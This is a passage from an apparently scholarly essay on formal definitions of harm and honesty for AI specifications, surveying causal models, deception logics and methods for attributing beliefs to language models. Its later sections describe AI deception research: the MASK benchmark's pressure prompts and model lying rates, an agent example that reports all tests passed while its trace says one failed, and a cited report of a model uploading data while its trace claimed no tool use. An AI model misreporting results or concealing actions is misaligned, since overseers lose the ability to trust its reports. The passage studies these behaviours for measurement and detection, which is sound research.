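- Treatment 2: a patient who dies is allergic, and she would have lived untreated if she is also robust. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Benefit is defined the same way, with a gain in place of the loss. Treatment 1 saves the 30% who are neither robust nor resistant, and treatment 2 saves the 40% who are neither robust nor allergic. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues propose that the agent instead maximise *U* − λ*h*, where a larger λ means more aversion to causing harm.

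The figure of 0.1 depends on the traits being independent. Treatment 2 would have an expected harm of 0.2 if every allergic patient were robust and 0 if none were. The survival rates would be the same in all three situations, so we cannot use them to work out which one we are in. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) similarly prove, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, that an observer cannot work out from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm the system's internal model predicts from its decisions.

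### Harm measured against a default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm as a yes-or-no matter and build it on actual causation, the relation between an event that happened and another event that it brought about. The usual test for this relation is "but for": the first event caused the second if the second would not have happened without the first. That test fails when a backup cause was waiting. Beckers and colleagues use a test of Halpern's that lets the modeller hold some facts fixed while changing the supposed cause. It is also contrastive, which means that it compares one particular alternative with what happened. *X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x*′ is an actual cause of outcome *o* rather than *o*′ if three conditions hold:

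- AC1: *X* = *x* and the outcome *o* both happened.
- AC2: for some set of other variables (possibly empty), holding them at their actual values and setting *X* to *x*′ gives *o*′, which differs from *o*.
- AC3: *X* = *x* has no superfluous parts.

If the set in AC2 is empty, this is the but-for test. The definition of harm adds a utility *u* between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility *d*, which need not belong to any particular action. *X* = *x* harms a person if

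- H1: the utility of her actual outcome *o* is below *d*; and
- H2: for some alternative *x*′ and some outcome *o*′ that is better for her, *X* = *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

It *strictly* harms her if, in addition,

- H3: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″), where *o*″ is the outcome that *x*′ would have produced with nothing held fixed.

H1 alone would count some successful operations as harm, because a patient whose disease has no lasting cure remains below the default of good health even after the operation succeeds. But if no alternative would have given her a better outcome, H2 is not met, so the definition does not count the operation as harm.

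### The heart attack, the golf clubs, the tip and the car

The philosopher Ben Bradley argues against the comparative account with the case of a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack seems harmful, even though the cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive.

Let *H* be 1 if he has the heart attack, *S* if it kills him, *K* if the cannonball kills him, and *D* if he dies. Given that the cannonball arrives,

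*S* = *H*
*K* = 1 − *S*
*D* = 1 if *S* = 1 or *K* = 1.

In the actual case, *H* = 1, so *S* = 1, *K* = 0 and *D* = 1. If we set *H* to 0, *K* becomes 1 and he still dies. The but-for test therefore finds no cause, and the formula of Richens and colleagues, with "no heart attack" as the default, gives a harm of 0. Under AC2 we may hold *K* at its actual value of 0 while setting *H* to 0, and then he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. With utility 1 for life, 0 for death and a default of 1, H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because he would have died without the heart attack too.

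Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one thief takes a man's golf clubs moments before another would have. They handle it with a second, path-specific version of their measure. The modeller chooses the causal paths through which the default action may have effects, and variables on the other paths keep their actual values. If we block the path from the heart attack to the cannonball, *K* stays at 0 and the harm is 1.

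Another golf club case concerns failing to benefit someone. A man considers giving his friend a set of clubs but decides to keep them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that the man harmed him. Suppose the friend's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. H2 holds, because keeping the clubs caused the worse outcome. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 0, since nothing in the story entitles the friend to the clubs. H1 then fails, because the friend's utility of 0 is not below the default. Richens and colleagues make keeping the clubs the default action, which is what the man did, so the harm is 0.

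Both papers then change the story. In Beckers and colleagues' version, the man is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy clubs at the start of every past season but doesn't this year. The default utility rises to 1, so the caddy has suffered harm. In Richens and colleagues' version, a shop clerk withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for. The default action is to hand them over, so the harm is 1.

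The case of the unpaid tip has the same equations and can have the same utilities. A diner considers tipping the waiter but keeps the money. Beckers and colleagues say this harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips and almost always gets one, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Only the default utility differs between the two models. It is 1 for the United States and 0 for the European country.

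The last case is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit that car within 8 seconds, but its rules allow 10 seconds for the driver, Bob, to react to an alert. It steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob, though less than the collision would have. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the other car.

Suppose that the car has only two options, steering into the fence (*F* = 1) and doing nothing (*F* = 0), and that the default utility is 1.

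1. H1 holds, because 0.5 < 1.
2. H2 holds. The car did not in fact hit the stationary car. If we hold that fixed and set *F* to 0, it hits nothing and Bob's utility is 1.
3. H3 fails. With nothing held fixed, *F* = 0 leads to the collision, and 0.5 is greater than 0.

The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Step 2 relies on the car continuing straight and missing the obstacle, which neither option could have produced. With doing nothing as the default, the measure of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0.

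Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. To represent this, we add a third option, *F* = 2, with utility 1. H3 now holds for the new alternative, since 0.5 ≤ 1, and the car has strictly harmed him. If alerting Bob also becomes the default action, the other measure rises from 0 to 0.5.

Bob's objection mixes two questions. The first is the factual question of whether he could have reacted in time. If he couldn't, *F* = 2 ends in the same collision as *F* = 0, and strict harm disappears again. Tests in a driving simulator would provide some evidence on this. The second is whether the model should include an option that the manufacturer had ruled out, which simulator tests can't settle.

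### Cases with the same equations and different verdicts

Richens and colleagues present two stories with the same causal model. In the first, Bob has $2 and a thief, Eve, is about to take both. Alice robs him of $1 first, which makes Eve give up. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob in the first story, but the philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg hold that she did not harm him in the second.

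Bob's possible outcomes score 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. In both stories he gets 1 when Alice acts, would have got 0 if she had done nothing, and would have got 2 if neither woman had acted. The original measure gives no harm in either story, because Alice's act raises Bob's score from 0 to 1. The path-specific measure, which holds Eve's act at "did not happen", gives a harm of 2 − 1 = 1 in both. To get the expected verdicts, Richens and colleagues use the path-specific measure for the robbery and the original one for the shooting. They conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because direct harm and total harm differ. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, with the best outcome as the default, both acts are harm but not strict harm, like the car's.

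Another case from Richens and colleagues is a counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives, so the officer's inaction is an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of death, because otherwise the sharpshooter who killed the soldier did not harm him. The definition therefore implies that the officer also harmed the soldier, even strictly, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

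This objection is serious because the same step produces the unwanted verdict here and the right verdict on the heart attack. In both cases, changing the event would have triggered a second threat, and the modeller keeps that threat switched off. The path-specific measure avoids the problem only because the modeller can block the path in one case and leave it open in the other. Neither set of equations represents the difference people may see between a heart attack that kills and an officer who merely fails to rescue. Beckers and colleagues want omissions to count as causes, since someone who promised to water a neighbour's plants and didn't may well have caused harm.

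### How much the modeller can adjust

The defaults in the golf club and tip cases follow the verdicts exactly.

| Case | Expected verdict | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs withheld from a friend | No harm | Keep them | Having no new clubs |
| Clubs withheld from the caddy | Harm | Give them | Having new clubs |
| Unpaid tip, Europe | No harm | Don't tip | Getting no tip |
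| Unpaid tip, United States | Harm | Tip | Getting a tip |

Once H2 holds, the default utility alone decides whether there was harm. If a person's outcome has utility 0.5, a default of 0.6 makes it harm and a default of 0.4 does not. When the default is an action, the modeller can always get a harm of 0 by choosing the agent's actual action as the default, and a positive harm by choosing one that would have turned out better. If the modeller sets a separate default for each of ten unrelated cases, and each case has a better alternative, either definition can match all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of verdicts. Matching the list that philosophers expect is therefore no evidence for either definition.

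The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. In a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica saves Betty's life by pulling her out of a river, but breaks her arm in the process. If the model's only alternative is to leave Betty in the water, then Veronica did not harm her, whatever the default. If the model also includes pulling her out without breaking her arm, then Veronica harmed her if the default is being safe with an unbroken arm, but not if the default is drowning. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about which variables and which default to choose.

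The choice of default can also affect decisions. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who can stay on a medicine that keeps her stable, with utility 0.5, or have an operation that will probably cure her but may kill her. If the default is full health, the operation has the lower expected harm. If she has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and becomes the better choice.

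In the same paper they return to the two treatments. The amount of harm is now the gap between the actual utility and either the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with the other and with no treatment. Treatment 2 then harms all 20% of patients whom it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have lived under treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The expected harms of treatments 1 and 2 are therefore 0.16 and 0.2, compared with 0 and 0.1 in the other paper. Treatment 2 is more harmful in both papers, but treatment 1 harms patients only under the definition used here.

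Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, which is a problem for a rule that only minimises harm. Under the rule of Richens and colleagues, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the rule prefers no treatment only if λ is greater than 3. But they consider λ = 100 when they apply the rule to a real drug, so the objection partly applies to their rule too. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors usually call a drug harmful when it does worse than a placebo, and less effective when it does worse than the best alternative for a particular patient.

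Defaults matter even more in a safety proof. If the default utility is 0, the lowest possible value, or the default action is whatever the system does, H1 can never hold. Every system is then provably harmless, because the specification is equivalent to "true".

The definitions can still fail when a single case requires different verdicts for two agents. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice, who has no obligation to Bob, keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to him. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve harmed Bob, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of his actual outcome. But Alice could have prevented the robbery by giving him the clubs, so H1 and H2 hold for her as well, and no choice of default utility gives the result that Eve harmed Bob and Alice did not. Richens and colleagues' measure gives both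 verdicts correctly, but partly because it allows a separate default action for each agent, which is one more thing to adjust.

In another of their cases, a modeller could get the right answer from the definition only by choosing a very strange default. Bob has $1. Alice steals $50 from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $50. He ends up with the $1 he started with, so if the default is $1, the theft did him no harm. To count the full $50 as harm, the default has to be at least $51, which is more than he had at the start or the end.

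### Is the freedom a feature?

Beckers and colleagues call this flexibility a feature of their account because it exposes what people disagree about. People who dispute whether a doctor harmed a patient in great pain by ending her life may agree on every fact and differ only on the default. In another of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. Her family compares her death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital compares it with the outcomes possible under its policy of using the system, which it considers the best policy available. Richens and colleagues defend default actions in a similar way, arguing that the effect of a drug also depends on what researchers compare it with, and nobody thinks this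 makes drug effects meaningless.

These replies help clarify a dispute, because the family and the hospital can argue about which comparison is fair instead of about the word "harm". The replies do not help establish whether the definition captures the informal notion, since a definition that can represent both sides of every dispute gets no support from agreeing with either. Beckers and colleagues complain that a modeller can tailor the results of the rival measure by choosing the causal paths, but their own default utilities allow the same tailoring.

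### What would make the cases a real test

The simplest remedy is to fix the default before looking at any verdicts. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) does this for a system that helps experts classify things such as images. The system shortens the list of possible labels, and the expert has to choose from the shorter list. The default is always the same expert working alone, and the system causes harm when she would have been right alone but is wrong with the shorter list. The user also sets in advance how often such harm may happen.

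Suppose an expert working alone labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and the system's list leaves out the right label for 5 of those 80. Straitouri and colleagues show that the harm is exactly 5% if shortening a list never makes an expert miss a right label that is still on it. Nobody can verify this assumption, because it compares two choices that the same person would have to make in the same situation. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that the success rate does not fall when the list gets shorter, but it gives only a range for the harm. If the list includes the right label for 15 of the 20 images that the expert got wrong alone, the harm is between 5% and 20%. Straitouri and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies with human participants.

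Richens and colleagues also use a fixed default, a dose of zero, in their model of a real drug, the antipsychotic aripiprazole. In the model, the dose with the greatest expected effect is 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose cuts the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

The baseline is obvious in both of these applications, but not for the pharmacy assistant in the earlier list, because a customer who gets no reply might read the packet, ask a pharmacist or guess. The author could still apply one general rule to every case, for instance that the default is whatever the person had before the action. This rule gives the expected verdict on the heart attack and on the friend's golf clubs, but not on the caddy or on the theft that Eve made up for. Because the rule can fail, its successes are some evidence for it.

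The second remedy is to test the definition on held-out cases, using causal models built by someone who does not know the expected verdicts. Otherwise an author who fixes the default in advance can still get any verdict by adding an option such as "alert the driver" to the model.

The third is to ask people who did not write the definition. The verdicts in both 2022 papers come from their authors' intuitions and from other philosophers, and in *Quantifying Harm* Beckers and colleagues call for empirical studies of what determines the default. They cite one experiment, by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people chose between options with money at stake. Participants chose differently when the setting was described as high-value than when it was described as low-value, although the possible sums and their probabilities were the same and participants knew that the setting did not affect the odds.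 A default that shifts with the setting would explain this, but so would a change in the utility function, which is the explanation Rigoli and colleagues give. The participants were also choosing for themselves, not judging whether anyone had been harmed.

Psychologists have studied judgements of causation and moral permissibility in more detail. *MoCa* (2023), which compares language models' judgements with people's, lists factors from that research, including whether the agent knew what she was doing, whether she acted or failed to act, whether the harm was a means to her end or a side effect, and whether it would have happened anyway. The 2022 definitions deal with the last of these in detail. Neither has a term for what the agent knew or intended, and both treat an omission as another value of a variable. If ordinary judgements of harm also depend on these factors, the definitions will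 fail in predictable cases, such as that of the officer on the river bank. But someone can think an act impermissible without thinking it harmful, so results about one judgement may not apply to the other.

A direct test would need two groups of people. The first group would read each story up to the decisive act and say what the person in it could reasonably expect, which would set the default. The second would read the whole story and say whether the act harmed that person. A single group might adjust its answers about expectations to fit its verdicts on harm. The definition would have to predict the second group's verdicts from the first group's defaults. On forty clear cases, half of them cases of harm, random guessing would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time.

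It would also have to do better than the simple rule that a person suffers harm if she ends up with less than she could expect. This rule needs no causal model, and it gives the expected verdict on all four cases in the table. A survey that used only the golf club and tip cases therefore could not show that H2 and H3 add anything. It would need pre-emption cases, and cases in which someone ends up with less than she could expect but the agent had nothing to do with it.

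### Whether to give up on harm

In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote from his 2012 paper *Doing away with harm*, Bradley says that the comparative account of harm faces seemingly fatal counterexamples and that no alternative has caught on. He thinks past definitions have failed because "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble", and he wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. He regards pre-emption and the difficulty of distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit as very serious problems.

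Beckers and colleagues believe that their definition solves both problems. Their solution to pre-emption is general, though the drowning soldier case shows its drawback. Their solution to the other problem is a default that the modeller chooses for each case, and Bradley could reply that this only moves the disorder into the default. The robbery and shooting cases also support him, because Richens and colleagues could get both verdicts right only by splitting harm in two.

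But the notion of harm can be disordered in borderline cases and still be clear in others. If a reply leads a customer to take a double dose and damage her liver, we can see that it harmed her without a theory of defaults. Legislators would also find the word hard to give up. The European Union's proposed AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the European Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition of harm.

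A specification writer can follow Bradley's advice and drop the word "harm" even if others keep using it. For the pharmacy assistant, "does not harm the customer" could become three conditions: a reply must not (1) leave her in worse health than if the assistant had not replied, (2) cause her an injury, even one she would have suffered anyway, or (3) omit a warning she was entitled to. It is disputed whether the assistant harmed the customer who asked only for a price and fell ill because nobody told her that two medicines react badly together, but its reply fairly clearly breached the third condition. The conditions need different baselines, and each can be proved separately.

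## Testing definitions of honesty and tying belief to a real system

Definitions of honesty don't have the adjustable default that a definition of harm needs, but nearly all of them refer to what the speaker believes. In a story about people, the storyteller can state what a character believes. Researchers have to find out what a language model believes, and they have not agreed on how.

### Truthfulness and honesty in a causal model

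In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish truthfulness, which depends only on the facts, from honesty, which depends on what the speaker believes. They express both with causal influence diagrams, which are causal models with extra variables for an agent's decisions and the utility it tries to maximise. The diagram *M*\* represents the real environment, and *M*ᴬ represents the environment as the agent believes it to be. The agent observes the values *o* of some variables, receives a question about a variable *Y*, and answers *y*.

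- The answer is truthful if and only if *Y* = *y*.
- The answer is honest if and only if, for every possible value *y*′, Prᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Prᴬ(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*), where Prᴬ is the probability according to *M*ᴬ.

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, given what it has observed. Friedl and colleagues assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that the agent is never wrong about its own observations.

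A football referee can be honest without being truthful in two ways. Suppose his linesmen are right about offside 99% of the time, and he follows them when they are wrong. His call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Now suppose the linesmen are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes and ignores them. His false call is again honest, but this time he made it because his model of the world was wrong.

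Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide when neither problem arises. They assume first that the observations determine the answer, so that *M*\* gives probability 1 to a single value of *Y* whatever the agent observes. They also assume that the agent is highly capable, losing little expected utility compared with the best policy even when the environment changes. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that loses at most δ has a model whose probabilities are wrong by at most some constant times δ. When δ is small enough, that error is below ½ and the agent gives the true value a probability above ½. Its best guess is then true, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

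The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision, the decision affects only the agent's utility, and the best policy depends on the circumstances. Its most restrictive assumption is that observations settle the question. The referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time does not meet this assumption, however capable he is. Developers therefore cannot use this theorem to justify substituting truthfulness for honesty on questions where the evidence leaves some doubt.

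### Lies, bullshit and deception

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a modal logic, which adds operators for attitudes and actions to ordinary logic. B*ₐ*σ means that agent *a* believes σ, I*ₐ*σ that *a* intends σ, and C*ₐᵦ*σ that *a* communicates σ to *b*. They define:

- Sincere communication: C*ₐᵦ*σ ∧ B*ₐ*σ
- Lie: C*ₐᵦ*σ ∧ B*ₐ*¬σ ∧ I*ₐ*B*ᵦ*σ
- Bullshit: C*ₐᵦ*σ ∧ ¬B*ₐ*σ ∧ ¬B*ₐ*¬σ

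A liar says something she believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. A bullshitter, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, says something without believing it either true or false. A speaker who says σ and intends the hearer to believe it must therefore be sincere (if she believes σ), lying (if she believes its negation) or bullshitting (if she believes neither).

The definition of a lie comes from the philosopher James Mahon, who compared twelve definitions and found a case that this one misses. A crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells the agent that the organisation has no informants. The boss cannot intend the agent to believe this, since the agent knows that he is an informant. The boss only intends the agent to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues therefore define a second kind of lie, with I*ₐ*B*ᵦ*B*ₐ*σ in place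 of I*ₐ*B*ᵦ*σ.

In *Truth, Lies and BS*, Caminada defines lying as uttering *p* while knowing, rather than just believing, that *p* is false. People can know only what is true, so under this definition a lie has to be false.

Defining deception also requires an account of what the speaker intends. Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt studied deception in 2023 using structural causal games, which are causal models with several agents. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the test for intention, under which an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be willing to choose a different policy were that outcome certain to happen anyway.

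In one example, a sender is either strong or weak and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees the choice and decides whether to attack. Because the sender is rarely weak, its best policy is to always defend, and the target's best policy is to attack only if the sender retreats. If the target were certain not to attack, the sender would choose the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Defending when weak is therefore a bluff intended to prevent an attack. This test for intention refers only to behaviour, so researchers can apply it without looking inside the agent. Deception can then be defined, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that one does not believe oneself.

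Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, use simpler ingredients. The speaker has a belief base, a set of statements she takes to be true, and another belief base records the facts. An utterance is honest if its content holds in the speaker's belief base and dishonest otherwise, and it is true if its content holds in the factual one. This gives four types:

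| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
| Dishonest | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

The main example is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists ask the prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. He first says Madrid, which is an objective lie. When they press him again, he says the cemetery. Ramon happens to be there, so this is an erroneous lie. The Falangists find Ramon and kill him.

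### Five cases

The following cases test all four approaches:

1. Sincere mistake: a pharmacy assistant believes that the shop closes at six and tells a customer so, but it closes at five.
2. Misleading truth: a customer wants to know whether a medicine is still safe to buy, and asks whether the shop sold any yesterday. The assistant answers "yes, forty boxes", hoping she won't find out that the manufacturer recalled it this morning.
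3. Accidentally true lie: Pablo says that Ramon is at the cemetery.
4. Silence: a job applicant does not mention his criminal record, so that the employer will go on believing he has none.
5. No belief: a financial consultant confidently recommends shares, with no idea whether they are a better investment than bonds.

| Case | Friedl and colleagues | Sakama and colleagues | Icard and colleagues | Deception |
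|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | Honest, not truthful | Sincere | Erroneous truth | No |
| Misleading truth | Honest and truthful | Sincere | Objective truth | Yes |
| Accidentally true lie | Truthful, not honest | Lie | Erroneous lie | No |
| Silence | No verdict | Withholding information | No verdict | Yes |
| No belief | Honest | Bullshit | Dishonest | Only if the advice is bad and he wants the client to believe it |

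All four approaches treat the sincere mistake as people ordinarily would. The misleading truth shows that a specification requiring only honest answers is too permissive for an assistant that customers rely on, because the assistant can mislead them by choosing which truths to tell. Forbidding only deception would also be too permissive. Pablo tried to deceive the Falangists, but they ended up with a true belief, so he deceived no one. To exclude both kinds of behaviour, a specification needs one condition on the speaker's beliefs and another on the effect he intends.

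The consultant gets three different verdicts. If he thinks shares and bonds are equally likely to be the better investment, both answers are best guesses, so either is honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition. With ten equally likely options, all ten answers would be honest, however confidently he gave them. Friedl and colleagues deliberately read "what is the value of *Y*?" as a request for a best guess. They note that it could instead be a request for a value the agent actually believes, for the agent's probabilities, or for an expected value, and that each reading would need its own definition of honesty.

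Icard and colleagues make the opposite mistake. Their logic treats anything absent from the speaker's belief base as something he believes is false, so it classifies the consultant's advice as a lie. They acknowledge that their model cannot express bullshit and does not represent an intention to deceive. The classification matters because their program passes it to formal versions of several moral theories. Under the Kantian rule against dishonesty, for example, the program would forbid the consultant's advice for the same reason as Pablo's lies.

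Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that estimates the probability that statements are true. They call it honest if its estimates are calibrated and do not depend on the effects its answers will have. The system is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a body of data. If asked about the consultant's two investments, it should answer "50%" rather than pick one. An agent that gives its best guess in order to please the questioner could meet Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty but not this one, so a proof that a system meets one definition would not establish that it meets the other.

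### What ordinary speakers count as a lie

Pablo's statement about the cemetery is a lie under Sakama and colleagues' definition but not under Caminada's, because Ramon was in the cemetery and Pablo therefore could not have known that he was elsewhere. Philosophers also disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive.

Because "lie" is an everyday word, how people use it is evidence about which definition is adequate. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay treated the English word as a prototype concept, so a statement can be closer to or further from a typical lie. *Lying despite telling the truth*, a 2016 paper by Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, is about accidentally true lies. Icard and colleagues draw on both papers for their two kinds of lie.

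A survey can show which features matter only if it varies them separately. Eight stories cover every combination of whether the statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether she intends to deceive. In a typical lie all three are true, so a survey of typical lies alone could not distinguish between definitions. If judgements come in degrees, a yes-or-no formula should match them on the clearest stories, and its author should treat the stories in between as disputed.

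A developer can avoid this dispute by writing a specification that forbids the assistant from asserting what it believes to be false, without using the word "lie". An assistant that tries to mislead a customer but happens to tell her the truth has a serious fault, whether or not people would call its statement a lie.

### What a language model believes

That specification still contains the word "believes", and how to apply it to a machine depends on the theory of belief. Friedl and colleagues explain that representationalists focus on internal states that represent the world, while dispositionalists define belief by how it shows in behaviour. A representationalist would therefore look inside the network, and a dispositionalist would question it or watch what it does.

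The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when someone asks the way to the French capital. They found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, which they take as evidence that the models have beliefs to measure. But if training has taught a model to give the same false answer everywhere, this method will count that answer as the model's belief and detect no lie, even if the network also represents the true answer. Consistency on a few questions is also a much weaker requirement than the one in Sakama and colleagues' logic, in which an agent believes every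 logical consequence of its beliefs.

Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, treat this thinking trace as direct evidence of what a model judges at the moment it makes a claim. They define an "honesty bug" as a case in which the context *x* requires faithful communication, *F*(*x*) = 1, and for some proposition *p*

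*S*(*jₚ*, *p*) ≠ *S*(*y*, *p*).

Here *jₚ* is the model's judgement about *p* when it makes the claim, *y* is its output, and *S* is 1 if the judgement or output affirms *p* and 0 if it denies *p*. The condition on *x* excludes games such as Werewolf, where the rules permit players to deceive each other. The definition also excludes omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence, so the silence, the misleading truth and the consultant's advice would not count as bugs.

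Xiao and colleagues accept only the original trace as direct evidence, not a summary or a later explanation, but companies do not always provide the original. Traces can also be incomplete or wrong. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere on a model that tried to upload something to an external destination, even though its trace described responding without using any tools.

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activations. They train a probe, usually a small classifier, to predict from those activations whether a statement is true. Networks represent facts about their subject matter. Ren and colleagues cite Othello-GPT, which internally represents the board in the game Othello. But a network may also represent what most people think or what a textbook would say. If the truth, popular opinion and textbook answers all agree on the statements used to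 train a probe, its success doesn't show which of them it detects. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses this problem.

A fourth method infers the causal model *M*ᴬ from behaviour, by changing the environment and observing how the agent's policy changes. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI weather reporter that learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If it then stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from temperature and rainfall, its behaviour fits a model in which the gauge no longer depends on the wind.

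This inference requires assumptions about what the agent wants. Suppose an agent must say whether a program passes its tests, and it assigns probability *q* to the program passing. If every correct answer earns 1 point, the agent should say "pass" when *q* > 1/2. If a correct "pass" earns 3 points and a correct "fail" earns 1, it should say "pass" when 3*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/4. Someone who hears "pass" but doesn't know the agent's goal cannot tell whether the agent thinks the program is likely to pass. Bellot and colleagues' result about predicted harm relies on a similar gap between an agent's behaviour and its internal model.

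### One report, different verdicts

The choice of method can decide whether a given output is honest. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent runs a set of software tests and one fails. Just before the agent reports the result, its trace contains the words "One test failed; the suite did not pass." The report says that all tests passed. Suppose that researchers also examine the agent in other ways and get these results:

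| Source of evidence | Finding | Belief attributed to the agent | Verdict on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking trace | "One test failed" | A test failed | Dishonest |
| Follow-up questions | "All passed", five times out of five | All tests passed | Sincere mistake |
| Internal probe | 50% probability that all passed | None | Inconclusive |
| Later behaviour | The agent repairs the failing code | A test failed | Dishonest |

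All four findings could be correct. The follow-up answers might be consistent because the agent is sticking to its report, or because the software around it has deleted the test result from its context. The agent might repair the code because it knows that a test failed, or because it was instructed to repair any code that looks weak. The test log proves that the report is false, but it does not show what the agent believed when it wrote the report. Without evidence of that belief, Xiao and colleagues would call the honesty verdict inconclusive.

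Anyone who offers a proof of honesty therefore has to state how they attribute beliefs to the system. If a developer proves that a system's statements always match a probe's output, she has proved that the system is honest only to the extent that the probe detects its beliefs. She needs experiments to show that it does, just as someone at the clinic has to check that a database field records allergies.

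### The MASK benchmark

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define lying as making a statement *S* that differs from one's belief *B*, with the intent that the receiver believe *S*. They measure accuracy by comparing *B* with the truth. A model that believes something false and states that belief is inaccurate but honest.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which the researchers keep 500 private to detect overfitting. Each has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of pressure prompt. Four push a model to deny well-known facts, invent statistics, repeat an earlier falsehood, or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. The other two ask for disinformation,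 or give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else.

The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt. Separately, it answers three neutral questions about the same proposition, and two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no.
2. Another language model works out which answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the tested model has "no belief".
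3. A program compares the statement with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose figures they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0%. No model they show gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current systems. The study's design still shows how researchers can test a measure of honesty.

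### Does MASK measure honesty?

Psychologists look for two kinds of validity in a test meant to measure something they cannot observe directly. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other measures of the same thing, preferably ones that work differently. It has discriminant validity if it does not mainly measure something else. For example, an arithmetic test written in difficult English may mostly measure reading ability.

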